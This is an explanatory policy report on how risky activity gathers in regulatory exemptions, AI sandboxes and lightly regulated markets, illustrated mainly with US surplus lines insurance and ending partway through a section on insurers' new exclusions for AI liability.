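# Where risky AI deployments concentrate when regulation leaves exemptions, sandboxes and lightly regulated markets

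## Exemptions, sandboxes and how to tell whether risk gathers in them

A regulatory exemption excuses certain people, firms or transactions from all or part of a body of rules. Legislation is full of exemptions, and many aren't labelled as such. Bradford (2004) points out that a rule about "all green objects" implicitly exempts objects of every other colour. The European Union's AI Act exempts systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research and, with some exceptions, systems under open-source licences.

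A residual lane is a lawful way for an activity to avoid some or all of the rules that govern similar activities. The main lane is the set of rules it would otherwise face. Residual lanes include exemptions, supervised waivers and lightly regulated market segments. Under a supervised waiver, a regulator relaxes certain rules or penalties for a participant for a limited time and monitors the results, as many regulatory sandboxes do. Article 57 of the European Union's AI Act, for example, spares sandbox participants administrative fines if they keep to an agreed plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith, though they stay liable for any damage to third parties. In a lightly regulated segment, a whole class of sellers or products faces lighter rules. Examples are surplus lines insurers, which may lawfully cover risks in a US state where they have no licence, and shadow banks, which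 do a bank's work without taking deposits or being fully supervised as banks.

The worry about all of these routes is concentration, meaning that high-risk cases make up a larger share of a residual lane than of the activity as a whole. For AI, the question is whether the riskiest deployments move to the places with the least oversight, and whether anyone would notice. A lane is a blind spot if the regulator cannot measure its size, risk or harm. Such a lane may be harmless or very harmful, and no one outside it can tell which.

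### Why legislators leave these routes open

Existing rules fit some new products badly, and a waiver lets people try those products before the law is updated. Regulators can also learn from the trial. The aims of sandboxes listed in Recital 139 of the AI Act include improving authorities' understanding of emerging risks and providing lessons for later changes to the law.

The other common motive is to spare small firms. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, extended relief for small and medium-sized companies to somewhat larger ones, called "small mid-caps", on the ground that they face similar administrative burdens. *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, by the law firm Steptoe, gives the limits as fewer than 750 employees and either turnover of at most €150 million or a balance sheet of at most €129 million. Companies within those limits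 get simpler technical documentation, privileged access to sandboxes and special consideration when authorities set penalties.

There is a decent economic case for exempting small firms. Much of the cost of compliance is fixed, so it weighs more heavily on a small firm, while the benefit of regulating a firm tends to grow with its size. In a second article, Bradford (2004) modelled these tendencies and found that they favour small-business exemptions under any assumptions. The result becomes ambiguous once the model includes the costs of drafting the exemption, policing it and dealing with firms that game it. Suppose that regulating a group of firms would cost €10 million and prevent €8 million of harm. Exempting them would bring a net gain of €2 million, but the costs of gaming and enforcement could cancel it out.

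Company size is also a poor measure of risk. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that most risks vary continuously while thresholds are sharp cutoffs, and that thresholds are biased towards what regulators can measure. A company with 749 employees can deploy the same model in the same hospitals as a company with 751.

### Sorting by design, arbitrage and adverse selection

Risk can gather in an exemption or sandbox by design, because legislators want hard or novel cases handled outside the main rules. A sandbox that admits only innovative systems will hold unusually many systems with no track record, so a high-risk share well above average is a sign that the entry rule works. The sensible response is to provide enough staff to oversee these cases, attach conditions, keep the power to stop a trial, and check that the cases admitted are the ones legislators intended.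 Closing the exemption or sandbox would push those cases back under rules that don't fit them, or end them.

Regulatory arbitrage means moving or relabelling an activity so that it faces lighter rules while its risk stays much the same. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) give an example in *Red Teaming AI Policy*. When the European Union began to regulate genetically modified organisms, seed producers turned to radiation and mutagenic chemicals to create crops with similar qualities that did not legally count as "genetically modified".

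Ordinary financial arbitrage closes the price gap it exploits, because traders buy the cheaper version of an asset and sell the more expensive one until the prices meet. *The Law of Two Prices* (Partnoy, 2019) explains why regulatory arbitrage persists. If a financial institution must back a $100 share with extra capital at a cost of 1%, holding the share costs $101. An equivalent derivative with a charge of only 0.5% costs $100.50. Trading can't remove that 50-cent difference, which lasts until someone changes the rules.

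Goodhart (2008), in *The Boundary Problem in Financial Regulation*, described the same pressure from the regulator's side. An effective rule penalises the firms it covers relative to those just outside it, so business moves to the firms outside. Some movement is therefore to be expected when a rule works. Firms already outside a rule can also respond by staying there. Between 2003 and 2008 the US securities regulator postponed a costly audit requirement for companies with less than $75 million of publicly traded shares, and Gao, Wu and Zimmerman (2009), in *Unintended Consequences of Granting Small Firms Exemptions from Securities Regulation*, found that this gave some of them a reason to stay below the threshold.

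It is unclear how much of this happens in AI. Yew and colleagues cite estimates that compliance with the AI Act could cost as much as €400,000 for some systems, which gives firms a reason to avoid it, and they list many ways to follow the letter of the law while defeating its purpose. They concede that there was little documentation of firms doing so, so the list is a set of hypotheses accompanied by historical analogies. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* (2025) predicts that developers will choose whichever national sandbox looks least strict. In a post on the CLS Blue Sky Blog, *Technology Firms and the Limits on Regulatory Arbitrage* (2019), Partnoy argues that companies don't do more of this partly because restructuring also costs money, and they stop when the expected cost exceeds the gain.

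The remedy for arbitrage is to narrow the difference in treatment, for instance by defining an activity by what it does, so that relabelling it doesn't change which rules apply. Better monitoring helps the regulator see arbitrage but doesn't prevent it on its own.

Adverse selection can occur without any relabelling. A pool fills with worse risks because participants know more about their own risk than the overseer or insurer does. Suppose a waiver is available to every applicant on the same terms. Developers whose internal tests went badly have the most to gain from skipping the official review, since those whose tests went well can pass it without much trouble, and applications from the two groups may look identical. *Optimal Regulation with Exemptions* (Kaplow, 2017) presents a related formal model, in which the government observes how much each firm produces but not its type. The hidden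 trait in that model is productivity rather than dangerousness, so it shows how firms sort themselves on private information but not that the dangerous ones choose the exemption.

Insurers and sandbox managers need information to tell good applicants from bad ones. They can require test results before entry, review incident histories and set stricter terms as the risk rises. Equalising the rules between two regulatory routes would remove the incentive for arbitrage, but insurers and sandbox managers would still be unable to tell which applicants are good.

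### Size, mix and harm

A residual lane can be measured in three ways: by its share of all activity, by the proportion of its cases that are high-risk, and by its harm per unit of activity, such as injuries per thousand consultations. Kaplow shows why these measures can differ. Exempt firms may cause a disproportionate share of harm both because each unit of their output does more damage without the safeguards and because the exemption shifts more output to them.

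The two effects can go in opposite directions. Suppose a regulated firm makes 100 units, each causing one unit of harm. It cuts production to 40 to qualify for an exemption and drops its safeguards, so each unit causes two units of harm. Harm per unit doubles, but total harm falls from 100 to 80.

This invented example compares the three measurements. There are 1,000 AI deployments, 100 of them high-risk. When a new rule is introduced, 60 of the high-risk deployments and 90 of the others move into an exempt lane. The assumed rates, which are the same in either lane, are one serious incident a year for every ten high-risk deployments and one for every hundred of the others.

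| | Deployments | High-risk | High-risk share | Incidents a year | Incidents per 100 deployments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the rule | 1,000 | 100 | 10% | 19 | 1.9 |
| Main lane afterwards | 850 | 40 | 4.7% | 12.1 | 1.4 |
| Exempt lane afterwards | 150 | 60 | 40% | 6.9 | 4.6 |

The exempt lane now holds 15% of deployments but 60% of the high-risk ones, four times its proportional share. Likewise, 40% of the deployments in that lane are high-risk, compared with 10% originally. The totals are still 100 high-risk deployments and 19 incidents a year, so risk has moved without growing.

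The yearly total would grow if the lane weakened safeguards. If the 60 high-risk deployments there became twice as dangerous, the total would rise from 19 to 25. It would also grow if the lane drew in activity that the main rules had kept off the market. Adding 20 equally dangerous high-risk deployments to the original 60 would raise the total from 19 to 21.

We can't tell from the lane's growth alone whether risk has concentrated there. If the rule had moved 15 high-risk deployments and 135 others, the lane would still hold 15% of activity, but with no concentration of risk. If it had moved 150 ordinary deployments, the lane would be safer than the market they came from.

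The last column of the table shows 3.2 times the incident rate in the exempt lane as in the main lane, entirely because the exempt lane has a larger share of high-risk deployments. By assumption, the exemption made no deployment more dangerous. *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (2026) describes a check for this, the E-value. For an observed ratio of rates RR, a hidden factor can explain the whole difference only if its links with both the lane and the harm are at least RR + √(RR × (RR − 1)), which is about 5.9 for a ratio of 3.2. High-risk deployments are 8.5 times as common in the exempt lane as in the main one and cause ten times as many incidents, so both links exceed that threshold. A fair test of the exemption compares high-risk deployments in one lane with those in the other.

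Real incident counts are much less reliable than those in an invented example. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) describes the path to a public incident database as a series of filters. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI caused it, make a record that survives and get it to a person who will report it, and then the database has to pick up the report. Slow or diffuse harms in unregulated domains are among the least likely to get through. Deployments outside the main rules can therefore look safe because nobody is keeping records of the harm they cause. *Quantifying Automation Risk* recommends collecting audit data, including near misses, from the organisations that run the systems. It notes that aviation has a mature confidential reporting system, while healthcare AI has nothing as standardised.

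### Showing that the rule caused the move

Suppose the exempt lane in the example goes from empty to 150 deployments within a year of the new rule. The rule may have caused the increase, or the technology may have become cheap that year and the lane would have filled anyway. To tell which, researchers need to compare deployments before and after the rule with those in places or firms it did not affect, over the same period.

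The US Clean Air Act shows how risk can gather where regulation is lighter. Since the 1970s, it has put stricter requirements on factories in counties with dirty air than on those in cleaner counties. Becker and Henderson, in *Effects of air quality regulations on polluting industries*, found that the stricter regime cut the number of new plants in polluting industries by 26% to 45%. Industry also shifted toward single-plant firms, which faced lighter regulation, and the move to small new plants added to environmental damage.

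Curtis, Miao and colleagues (2025) re-examined the same law in *The Geographical Leakage of Environmental Regulation*, using census data covering two decades. They estimate that employment in the regulated counties fell by 25.2% relative to the unregulated ones. Some of the jobs had moved to the unregulated counties, so this figure overstates the share of jobs that disappeared. In the model they fitted to the data, 55% of the gap comes from decline in the regulated counties and 45% from growth in the unregulated ones. Nationwide production in polluting industries falls by only 1.3% in the model.

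So the comparison group must be somewhere the activity could not have moved. A more direct test is to follow the firms. Curtis and colleagues compared companies by the share of their workforce under the stricter rules. Output at unregulated plants rose more in companies where that share was larger, which is hard to explain unless firms were shifting production. They also warn that such shifts take a long time to show up in full. Most AI rules are only a few years old, so an early finding of no movement should count for little.

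A study of US election campaigns provides this kind of evidence for AI. Between 2019 and 2025, twenty-six states passed laws that prohibit deceptive AI-generated election content or require campaigns to disclose it. In *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026) ran detection software over the websites, emails and X posts of 12,977 candidates. In one statistical model, candidates under a prohibition produced 14.8% more AI content than candidates under no such law. The difference shrank to roughly zero in a second model, which allowed for fixed differences between states and between election years. Candidates for federal office produced modestly less AI content under a state law, but state and municipal candidates showed no detectable change.

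Gueorguieva and colleagues caution that none of this proves the laws changed anyone's behaviour. Leakage like that under the Clean Air Act is at least unlikely, since a candidate for the Ohio legislature can't run in Indiana instead. The larger problem is that the laws mostly target "materially deceptive" material while the software counts every kind of AI content, so a campaign that dropped its deepfakes and had a chatbot write its policy pages would look unchanged.

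## Surplus lines insurance in the United States

Surplus lines insurance has a much longer record than any exemption for AI. Each US state licenses insurers, known as admitted insurers, which must follow its rules on policy wording and prices. When admitted insurers decline a risk, every US jurisdiction lets a broker take it to a surplus lines insurer not licensed there. The trade also calls this market "excess and surplus", or E&S.

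The market takes four main kinds of business, according to AM Best's *Market Need for Specialized Expertise Propels US Surplus Lines Market* (2025), an annual report from a company that rates insurers' finances. Some risks are new, such as civilian drones. Some have a bad claims record or could end in catastrophe, such as explosives factories and vacant buildings in high-crime areas. Some are unique, such as a medical device still in clinical trials. The rest are too big, such as a chemical plant that could owe hundreds of millions of dollars after a toxic release. Legislators left the route open for cases like these, so the market's high share of difficult risks is intended. The record is more useful for finding out whether ordinary risks followed the difficult ones into the market, and whether any business returned to admitted insurers once they wanted it again.

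### From refusal to filing

Suppose the owner of a vacant warehouse in California wants fire insurance. The owner's usual agent, called the retail agent, first offers the risk to admitted insurers. This step is called the diligent search, and states differ on how much searching they require. Until July 2025, a Florida agent had to try at least three admitted insurers before placing a home in the surplus lines market, or at least one if the home would cost $700,000 or more to replace.

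If the admitted insurers refuse, the retail agent usually refers the warehouse to a surplus lines broker, who needs a special licence and must find an eligible insurer. A US insurer qualifies if it holds a licence in its home state and meets the minimum capital set by the buyer's state, which is generally higher than the minimum for admitted insurers. Kansas raised its minimum from $4.5 million to $15 million in 2025. Foreign insurers, including the syndicates at Lloyd's of London, can qualify through a quarterly list kept by the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the state regulators' joint body. To get on the list, they file audited accounts and details of their US trust accounts, and the NAIC checks their capital, underwriting and claims practices.

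The insurer and the owner agree on a price and policy wording, which California doesn't have to approve. The broker keeps the records and, if the state requires it, files an affidavit that the search took place. The broker also collects a premium tax and pays it to the state. SLIP+'s *WSIA SLAS States Report March 2026* (2026) lists rates from 1.5% in Idaho to 5% in North Carolina.

In 15 states the broker also deals with a stamping office. Stamping offices are non-governmental organisations that oversee the special requirements of surplus lines transactions (Risk & Insurance, *Surplus Lines Premiums Surge to $46.2 Billion in First Half of 2025*, 2025). They charge a small fee and publish totals from brokers' filings. California's tax is 3% and its stamping fee is 0.18% (PIA Western Alliance, *Surplus Lines*, 2026), which together would add $318 to a $10,000 premium.

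### What the law relaxes and what it keeps

The biggest relaxation is that a surplus lines insurer can charge whatever the buyer will pay and exclude losses that an admitted insurer would have to cover. Buyers also generally lose the protection of the guaranty fund, a state fund that pays claims, up to a limit, when an admitted insurer fails. The policy must carry a notice that the insurer isn't admitted and that the guaranty fund won't pay.

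The insurer's home jurisdiction still supervises its solvency. The buyer's state oversees the sale mostly through the broker, the only party it regulates directly. A broker who uses an ineligible insurer, or one that is financially unsound when cover begins, may have to pay the claims. Depending on the state, a broker who chose carefully may owe nothing if the insurer fails later.

Some states also limit surplus lines insurers' freedom over policy wording. Mississippi's insurance department applies the state's cancellation notice periods to surplus lines policies, and a 2025 Texas law on appraising disputed home insurance claims also covers surplus lines insurers.

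Congress changed part of this system in 2010 with the Nonadmitted and Reinsurance Reform Act, part of the Dodd-Frank financial reform. Under the act, only the buyer's home state regulates the transaction, so a company with warehouses in nine states follows one set of surplus lines rules. The act also stopped states from barring placements with foreign insurers on the NAIC's list.

The same law waived any state's diligent search requirement for large commercial buyers classed as "exempt commercial purchasers". Under FindLaw's *15 U.S.C. § 8205*, the broker must first disclose that admitted insurers may or may not offer the cover and may provide "greater protection with more regulatory oversight". The buyer must then ask in writing for a nonadmitted insurer. Congress presumably thought a large company could weigh the warning itself. As a side effect, these buyers can enter the market without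 anyone first establishing that an admitted insurer had refused them.

### Size and mix

Surplus lines premium before reinsurance was $42.6 billion in 2016 and has more than tripled since, according to NAIC figures in *The 2025 Surplus Lines Industry* (Daleo and Wilson, 2026). In 2025, 446 insurers and Lloyd's syndicates wrote this business, which made up about 12% of all US property and casualty premium.

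| Premium, $ billions | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liability, including product liability | 48.9 | 55.5 | 63.7 |
| Fire and allied lines | 31.2 | 34.9 | 35.9 |
| Commercial multiple peril (packages of property and liability cover) | 8.4 | 9.3 | 9.9 |
| Commercial auto | 5.4 | 6.5 | 7.2 |
| Marine | 5.2 | 5.0 | 5.2 |
| Everything else | 18.0 | 19.7 | 21.4 |
| Total | 117.1 | 130.9 | 143.3 |

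Liability accounted for $14.8 billion (about 56%) of the $26.2 billion increase over these two years. Property grew quickly until 2024 and then hardly grew.

AM Best's newer annual report, published in September 2026, gives the same total for 2025. Rosanes (2026), in *Surplus lines hit $143bn record as placement market shifts*, cites its finding that 2025 was the eighth consecutive year of double-digit growth. Growth in 2025 reaches double digits when measured from AM Best's 2024 total of $129.8 billion (10.4%), but not from the NAIC's $130.9 billion (9.5%). Woleben, Rupawala and Zawacki (2026), who count only insurers based in the United States, found growth of 7.8%.

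### Where the difficult risks are

Surplus lines insurers wrote 39% of general liability premium in 2025, Rosanes reports, compared with 12.9% of property and casualty premium overall. Their share also varies by location. They hold 62% of the market in the hurricane-prone US Virgin Islands and 5% in South Dakota, according to the NAIC's *2025 market share report* (2026).

These figures suggest concentration but don't establish it, because risk varies widely within a line of insurance. General liability, for example, covers both florists and demolition contractors. Comparing risks within a single line would be better, and cyber insurance allows a rough comparison. Small businesses typically get cyber cover as an endorsement, an add-on to an ordinary policy, and AM Best found that admitted insurers wrote 97% of the premium for these endorsements. Surplus lines insurers wrote most of the premium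 for separate cyber policies and more than three-quarters of it for excess policies, which larger buyers take out on top of their first layer of cover. The larger and more complicated cyber risks are therefore clearly concentrated in the surplus lines market.

It's much harder to say whether these policies produce more harm. Insurers publish loss ratios, which divide claims by premium, so a dangerous risk at a high price can have a lower loss ratio than a safe one at a low price. When surplus lines insurers were rapidly gaining cyber business, they paid out a smaller share of their premium than admitted insurers did. AM Best attributes this to new sellers charging high prices before they had old claims to pay. The gap has since closed. *US Cyber-Insurance Premium Growth Slows as Surplus Lines Expand* (2026) also reports that third-party claims have grown faster in the surplus lines segment,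 which is consistent with riskier business but could also result from the segment gaining more customers. Settling the question would require figures for claims per insured business, broken down by size and type, which insurers don't publish.

In home insurance, ordinary risks have followed difficult ones into the surplus lines market. Premium on surplus lines home policies rose 29.5% in 2025 to $4.14 billion, according to *US E&S Insurance Market Report* (Woleben and Zawacki, 2026). In Texas, which has hurricanes and hail, it grew 63.4%, while admitted home insurance grew 5.6%. In California it rose from $372.1 million in 2022 to $1.30 billion in 2025. The California business was at first mainly in places with high wildfire risk, but by 2025 surplus lines insurers were also covering urban homes of a kind that admitted insurers used to take.

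The rules for admitted insurers seem to have helped push California homes into the surplus lines market. Woleben and Zawacki blame wildfire losses together with a decade of limits on how far admitted insurers could raise their prices. If an admitted insurer can't charge enough to cover the expected losses, it withdraws, and a surplus lines insurer offers to cover the same house at a price that no regulator reviews. Because the fire risk stays the same, this looks more like regulatory arbitrage than sorting by design, although the homeowner wasn't trying to avoid a rule. Some insurance groups own both kinds of company, so a group could refuse a home through one subsidiary and insure it through another. Each urban home added this way also makes the surplus lines pool a little safer on average, so the pool can grow while its risk becomes less concentrated.

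Surplus lines home insurance premiums in Minnesota more than tripled in 2025, from $7.0 million to $22.8 million. Woleben and Zawacki connect the growth to hail, but in June 2025 a new law also lowered the minimum value of a home that surplus lines insurers could cover from $1.9 million to $500,000. Hail may explain why admitted insurers were retreating, but the lower minimum probably accounts for some of the growth, since it made many more homes eligible.

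### Whether the business goes back

In principle, some of this business should return to admitted insurers. They become more selective when losses mount, which sends business to surplus lines, then cut prices and win some of it back when profits recover. AM Best also describes a longer-term pattern, in which surplus lines insurers cover new risks until admitted insurers are ready to take them on. Cyber, environmental and employment practices insurance all began in surplus lines, and admitted insurers now sell all three.

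Surplus lines premium rose from $11.7 billion in 2000 to $38.7 billion in 2006. The clearest reversal followed, as premium fell for five years to $31.1 billion, a drop of almost a fifth. Premium for the whole industry barely changed between 2006 and 2011, so a general slump can't explain the fall. Surplus lines still kept most of its gain in market share, which had climbed from 3.6% to 7.7% and fell back only to 6.2%. Some of the decline may also have come from cheaper policies rather than departing customers, because premium depends on both the price and the number of policies.

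Cyber insurance has moved in the opposite direction from what the nursery theory predicts. Surplus lines insurers wrote 26.0% of cyber premium in 2018 and 60.6% in 2024. This supposedly mature risk returned to surplus lines during the hard market of 2020 to 2022, when cyber prices were high. Admitted insurers can evidently become unwilling to write a risk even after they have learned how to insure it.

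AM Best's *Surplus Lines Market Premium Moderates Through First Nine Months of 2025* described the flow of business from admitted insurers as tapering off. Wells (2026) reported in *Surplus Lines Leaders Remain Bullish on Outlook in a Shifting Market* that supply exceeded demand in some lines by October 2026. These conditions are another test of whether business will return to admitted insurers. If it does, the change should appear first in commercial property.

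So far, business has mostly not moved back from surplus lines to admitted insurers. Woleben and colleagues found that surplus lines premium for commercial property fell 2.8% in 2025, but price cuts could easily account for that. A finance executive at Ryan Specialty, a large wholesale broker, told investors that prices for big accounts fell by 25% to 35% in the fourth quarter. The executive also said that some small businesses, though not many, were moving back to admitted insurers. At Kinsale, a surplus lines insurer, small commercial property premium rose by 33.4%.

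The stamping offices' figures for the first half of 2026 look similar. PIA Western Alliance reports that total premium rose by only 2.8% over the same months of 2025, while the number of items that brokers filed rose by 16.9%. The average premium per item fell by 12%, from about $12,600 to $11,100. Property premium dropped 13.7%. Falling prices would produce this pattern, and so would a shift towards small policies such as home insurance, which grew by 20.2%. If there were a mass return to admitted insurers, the number of filings would be falling. Wholesale brokers, who profit from the market's growth, told Carrier Management in 2025 that requests for cover kept increasing even as competition did, and the filings support their account.

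Liability coverage looks even less likely to return to the admitted market. Its surplus lines premium rose 11.2% in the first half of 2026, and AM Best expects general liability and commercial auto to stay in surplus lines because lawsuits keep raising the cost of claims. The trend in home insurance differs by state. In California the surplus lines share of home premium rose from 6.2% to 7.3% in 2025, the year that new rules let admitted insurers use forward-looking catastrophe models and include the cost of reinsurance when setting prices. Those rules have had little time to work. In Florida the share fell from 5.1% in 2020 to 4.7% in 2025, helped by reforms that curbed lawsuits over claims and by several years of light catastrophe losses. In both states the share moved when conditions for admitted insurers changed, while the lighter rules for surplus lines stayed much the same.

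### The failure record

If surplus lines insurers take worse risks under lighter rules, they might fail more often. AM Best has counted failures in both markets since 1980. The averages of its yearly failure rates follow.

| Average share of insurers failing per year | Surplus lines | Admitted |
|---|---|---|
| 1980–2003 | 1.18% | 1.05% |
| 2004–2024 | 0.03% | 0.49% |
| Whole period | 0.65% | 0.78% |

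The lower average for surplus lines over the whole period comes entirely from the later years. From 2001 to 2003, 15 surplus lines insurers failed, and their failure rate was well above that of admitted insurers in each year. Between 2004 and 2017, no predominantly surplus lines insurer failed, while 241 admitted insurers did. The only surplus lines failure since the end of 2003 came in 2018, at a company that sold guarantees on private student loans. AM Best credits the improvement to freedom over prices and policy wording, careful selection of risks, ample reinsurance and better modelling. These reasons are plausible, but freedom over prices and wording can't explain the change by itself, because surplus lines insurers had it before 2004 too.

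Surplus lines insurers face lighter rules on their contracts, yet for two decades they have failed less often than other insurers. This suggests that lighter contract rules don't necessarily make insurers reckless. Higher capital requirements may have helped, as may solvency supervision, which the exemption leaves in place.

The comparison has several weaknesses. AM Best counts a failure when a court places an insurer in conservation, rehabilitation or liquidation, and it generally leaves out quieter interventions by regulators. Some of those are confidential, and a typical one takes about 18 months to become public. AM Best first counted 11 failures for 2023 across both markets and later raised the number to 13. The surplus lines group is so small that one failure can add more than half a percentage point to a year's rate. The table covers only US companies, but insurers based abroad and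 Lloyd's syndicates collected 26% of surplus lines premium in 2025.

AM Best began the series after a foundation linked to the surplus lines trade association commissioned a solvency study in 1994, and the foundation still commissions the annual report. Because the funder has ties to the industry, the report's explanations deserve more caution than its yearly counts, which are specific enough to check against court records.

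A bigger problem is that policyholders can lose out even when their insurer stays solvent, because it can exclude the losses they are most likely to suffer. A homeowner who discovers a wildfire exclusion after the fire has no cover, and that loss doesn't appear in AM Best's table. When a surplus lines insurer does fail, its customers usually have no guaranty fund to pay their claims, so they would be worse off than customers of admitted insurers even if both kinds of insurer failed at the same rate.

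The lack of recent failures may also make the newer companies look safer than they are. AM Best's count of US insurers that write mostly surplus lines rose from 148 in 2018 to 202 in 2024. Some are fronting companies, which issue policies that outside agents have underwritten and pass much of the risk on to reinsurers. Risk & Insurance's *Surplus Lines Market Growth Cools as Competition Intensifies* reports that regulators have been examining fronting companies' collateral and oversight more closely. Rosanes reports that AM Best again found no surplus lines failures for 2025, but liability claims can take years to arrive, so that result reflects policies sold some time ago. Policies sold cheaply in 2026 may not cause failures until the 2030s.

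### The fight over the diligent search

Some states are dropping the search requirement. Florida had already dropped it for most commercial risks and did the same for homes in July 2025. In August, North Dakota became the sixth state to abolish the search altogether, after Louisiana, Mississippi, Virginia, Wisconsin and Florida. Connecticut began waiving the search that October, but only when a retail agent uses a surplus lines broker with no corporate ties to the agent. Illinois and Minnesota have similar waivers.

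Supporters see the search as paperwork whose result the agent already knows. An agent who has placed fifty vacant warehouses knows which admitted insurers will refuse the next one, and a buyer who needs cover by Friday gains nothing from waiting for their refusal letters. Colorado's exemption follows this reasoning and applies when a wholesale broker knows the market and knows that no admitted insurer will take the risk. Connecticut's waiver presumably has a different rationale, that an agent who must share the commission with an unrelated broker has little reason to bypass a willing admitted insurer.

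A badly designed search rule can also block access to surplus lines entirely. New York law requires doctors to seek cover from a state malpractice pool first. The pool can't refuse anyone, so no doctor gets the refusal needed. The state Senate passed a repeal in 2025.

The argument for keeping the search is that it's the only point in the process where someone has to show that admitted insurers declined the risk. Without it, neither the state nor the buyer can easily tell whether admitted insurers refused the risk or a broker found it more convenient or profitable to place it elsewhere. Large companies can hire someone to read the exclusions, and Congress exempted them from the search only if they receive a warning and make a written request. A family buying a house has much less chance of judging an insurer's wording or finances. Surplus lines insurers had 88,314 Florida homeowner policies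 in May 2026 (Rohrer, 2026, *DeSantis Signs Bill to Push More Commercial Policies Out of Citizens*), and the state reviews neither their prices nor their wording.

A warning to the buyer of liability insurance also doesn't protect the people the buyer injures. A pedestrian hit by a taxi, for example, had no say in who insured it. New York City's taxi regulator adopted a rule, in force from January 2026, that restricts surplus lines insurance for taxis, commuter vans and ride-hailing cars. The trade associations opposed it, arguing that operators need an alternative when admitted insurers refuse to cover them. That objection has some force, since a pedestrian is worse off if hit by an uninsured taxi than by one with a surplus lines policy.

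Export lists are a sensible compromise. In 17 states, the insurance commissioner can list types of risk that admitted insurers rarely or never cover, and brokers can place those risks without first searching for an admitted insurer. Brokers avoid collecting pointless refusals, and a public official still decides which types of risk qualify. In 2025, Alaska's regulator added hotels and motels built before 1990 to its list but declined to add certain homes needing $1 million or more of cover. Insurance Journal's *Comments Due Soon on What Goes on WV Surplus Lines Export List* (2026) reported that West Virginia was inviting comments on its own list until September 2026.

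Data from Florida should eventually show whether abolishing the search diverts homes that admitted insurers would have taken. Surplus lines premium filed in the second quarter of 2026 was $5.4 billion, down 9.88% from a year earlier, according to the state's stamping office, FSLSO (2026). But property prices were falling over the same period, so these early figures can't settle the question. A fair test would compare the change in the number of homes with surplus lines cover from before to after July 2025 with the change in a similar state that kept the search.

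### What the filings show

Stamping offices give regulators a running count of transactions, which few residual lanes have. The Florida office's quarterly report, with data current to the end of July, covered policies that brokers had filed up to 30 June. It ranks insurers and types of coverage by premium. A regulator can therefore see within weeks whether home insurance is moving into surplus lines or one insurer has suddenly doubled its business.

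Stamping office data do not cover the whole country. Araullo (2026), in *E&S market posts premium growth amid early signs of rate softening*, puts 2025 premium in the 15 states with stamping offices at $90.3 billion, about 63% of the NAIC's national figure. Another nine states, including Colorado and Georgia, report through a shared electronic system, whose figures can jump for administrative reasons. In April 2026, Colorado and Kansas began accepting changes to policies dating back to 2022, and SLIP+'s *US States Stamping Office Report June 2026 Mid Year Assessment* (2026) warns that this will skew their later numbers.

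Because brokers supply the filings, a policy that a broker never files can go unnoticed. Since 2025, Tennessee has asked surplus lines insurers to submit their own policy data, which the state compares with the brokers' filings. This check costs little, and it works because two parties with separate records must report the same sale.

The published totals are a poor measure of danger. They give premium and number of items by type of coverage, but not how risky the buyers were, how many claims followed, how many claims insurers refused to pay or which losses the policies excluded. These gaps will matter for AI because surplus lines insurers are already taking on AI risks that admitted insurers avoid, according to Insurance Business' *Where admitted carriers retreat, E&S insurers are stepping in* (2026). In a table of premium by coverage, a liability policy for a company whose software gives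 medical advice could appear in the same row as one for a bowling alley.

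## AI liability cover leaving standard insurance policies

For years, most business insurance policies neither named AI nor excluded it. According to Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, insurers therefore paid for AI losses under general liability, professional liability and cyber policies, an arrangement coverage lawyers call "silent AI". If a hotel's policy covers injuries to guests, for example, it may cover an injury caused by dangerous advice whether a receptionist or a chatbot gave it.

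*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) estimates that more than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents was in silent cover as of March 2026, meaning policies that neither explicitly include nor exclude AI risks. AI agents can take actions such as moving money with little human oversight. Trout works for Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells AI insurance and gains if buyers distrust their existing policies. But the reinsurance broker Lockton Re also said in February 2026 that general liability insurers "do not currently model, underwrite, or price AI risks".

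Policyholders can't be sure of silent cover, since they may learn what it includes only when they claim. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a February 2026 ruling in which a Delaware judge found that more than 20 of Meta's insurers had no duty to defend it against thousands of social media addiction claims.

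### What the exclusions remove

Most US general liability insurers build their policies on standard forms from the Insurance Services Office (ISO), part of the analytics company Verisk. In January 2026, ISO introduced three optional exclusions for generative AI. The insurer W. R. Berkley had already written a broader exclusion. The table draws on Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026).

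| Exclusion | Policies it changes | Cover it removes |
|---|---|---|
| CG 40 47 | Commercial general liability | Bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" such as defamation, arising out of generative AI |
| CG 40 48 | Commercial general liability | Only personal and advertising injury arising out of generative AI |
| CG 35 08 | Liability for products sold and work completed | Bodily injury and property damage arising out of generative AI |
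| Berkley's "absolute" exclusion | Directors' and officers', professional, and fiduciary liability | Claims over the use or development of any AI, including a failure to spot AI content from a third party |

The ISO forms define generative AI as any system trained on data that can create "content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, by Big “I”, a trade association of insurance agents. That clearly includes chatbots. A model that only produces a credit score is a harder case, since an insurer could argue that a score is a response. The forms also use the words "arising out of", so if an engineer asks a chatbot to check the design of a bracket and the bracket later breaks and injures someone, a court may have to decide whether the injury arose out of the chatbot.

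Berkley's exclusion applies to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, by anyone. CSIS objects that a plaintiff's lawyer could remove a defendant's cover just by mentioning AI in the complaint. But a plaintiff who wants an insurer to pay has a reason to leave AI out of the complaint, so court records may understate how often AI was involved.

### Filing, approval and use

CSIS reports that more than 60 insurance groups, including Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb, Travelers, AIG and Great American, filed for AI exclusions in 2026. Big “I”'s *Discover the Endorsement and Exclusions Filing Trends for 2026* reports that seven insurers made over 60% of the generative AI filings from 1 January to 21 April, based on data from Insuraviews, a company that tracks insurers' filings. Liberty Mutual and AXA alone made almost 28%. About 40% of the exclusions were for umbrella and other excess policies.

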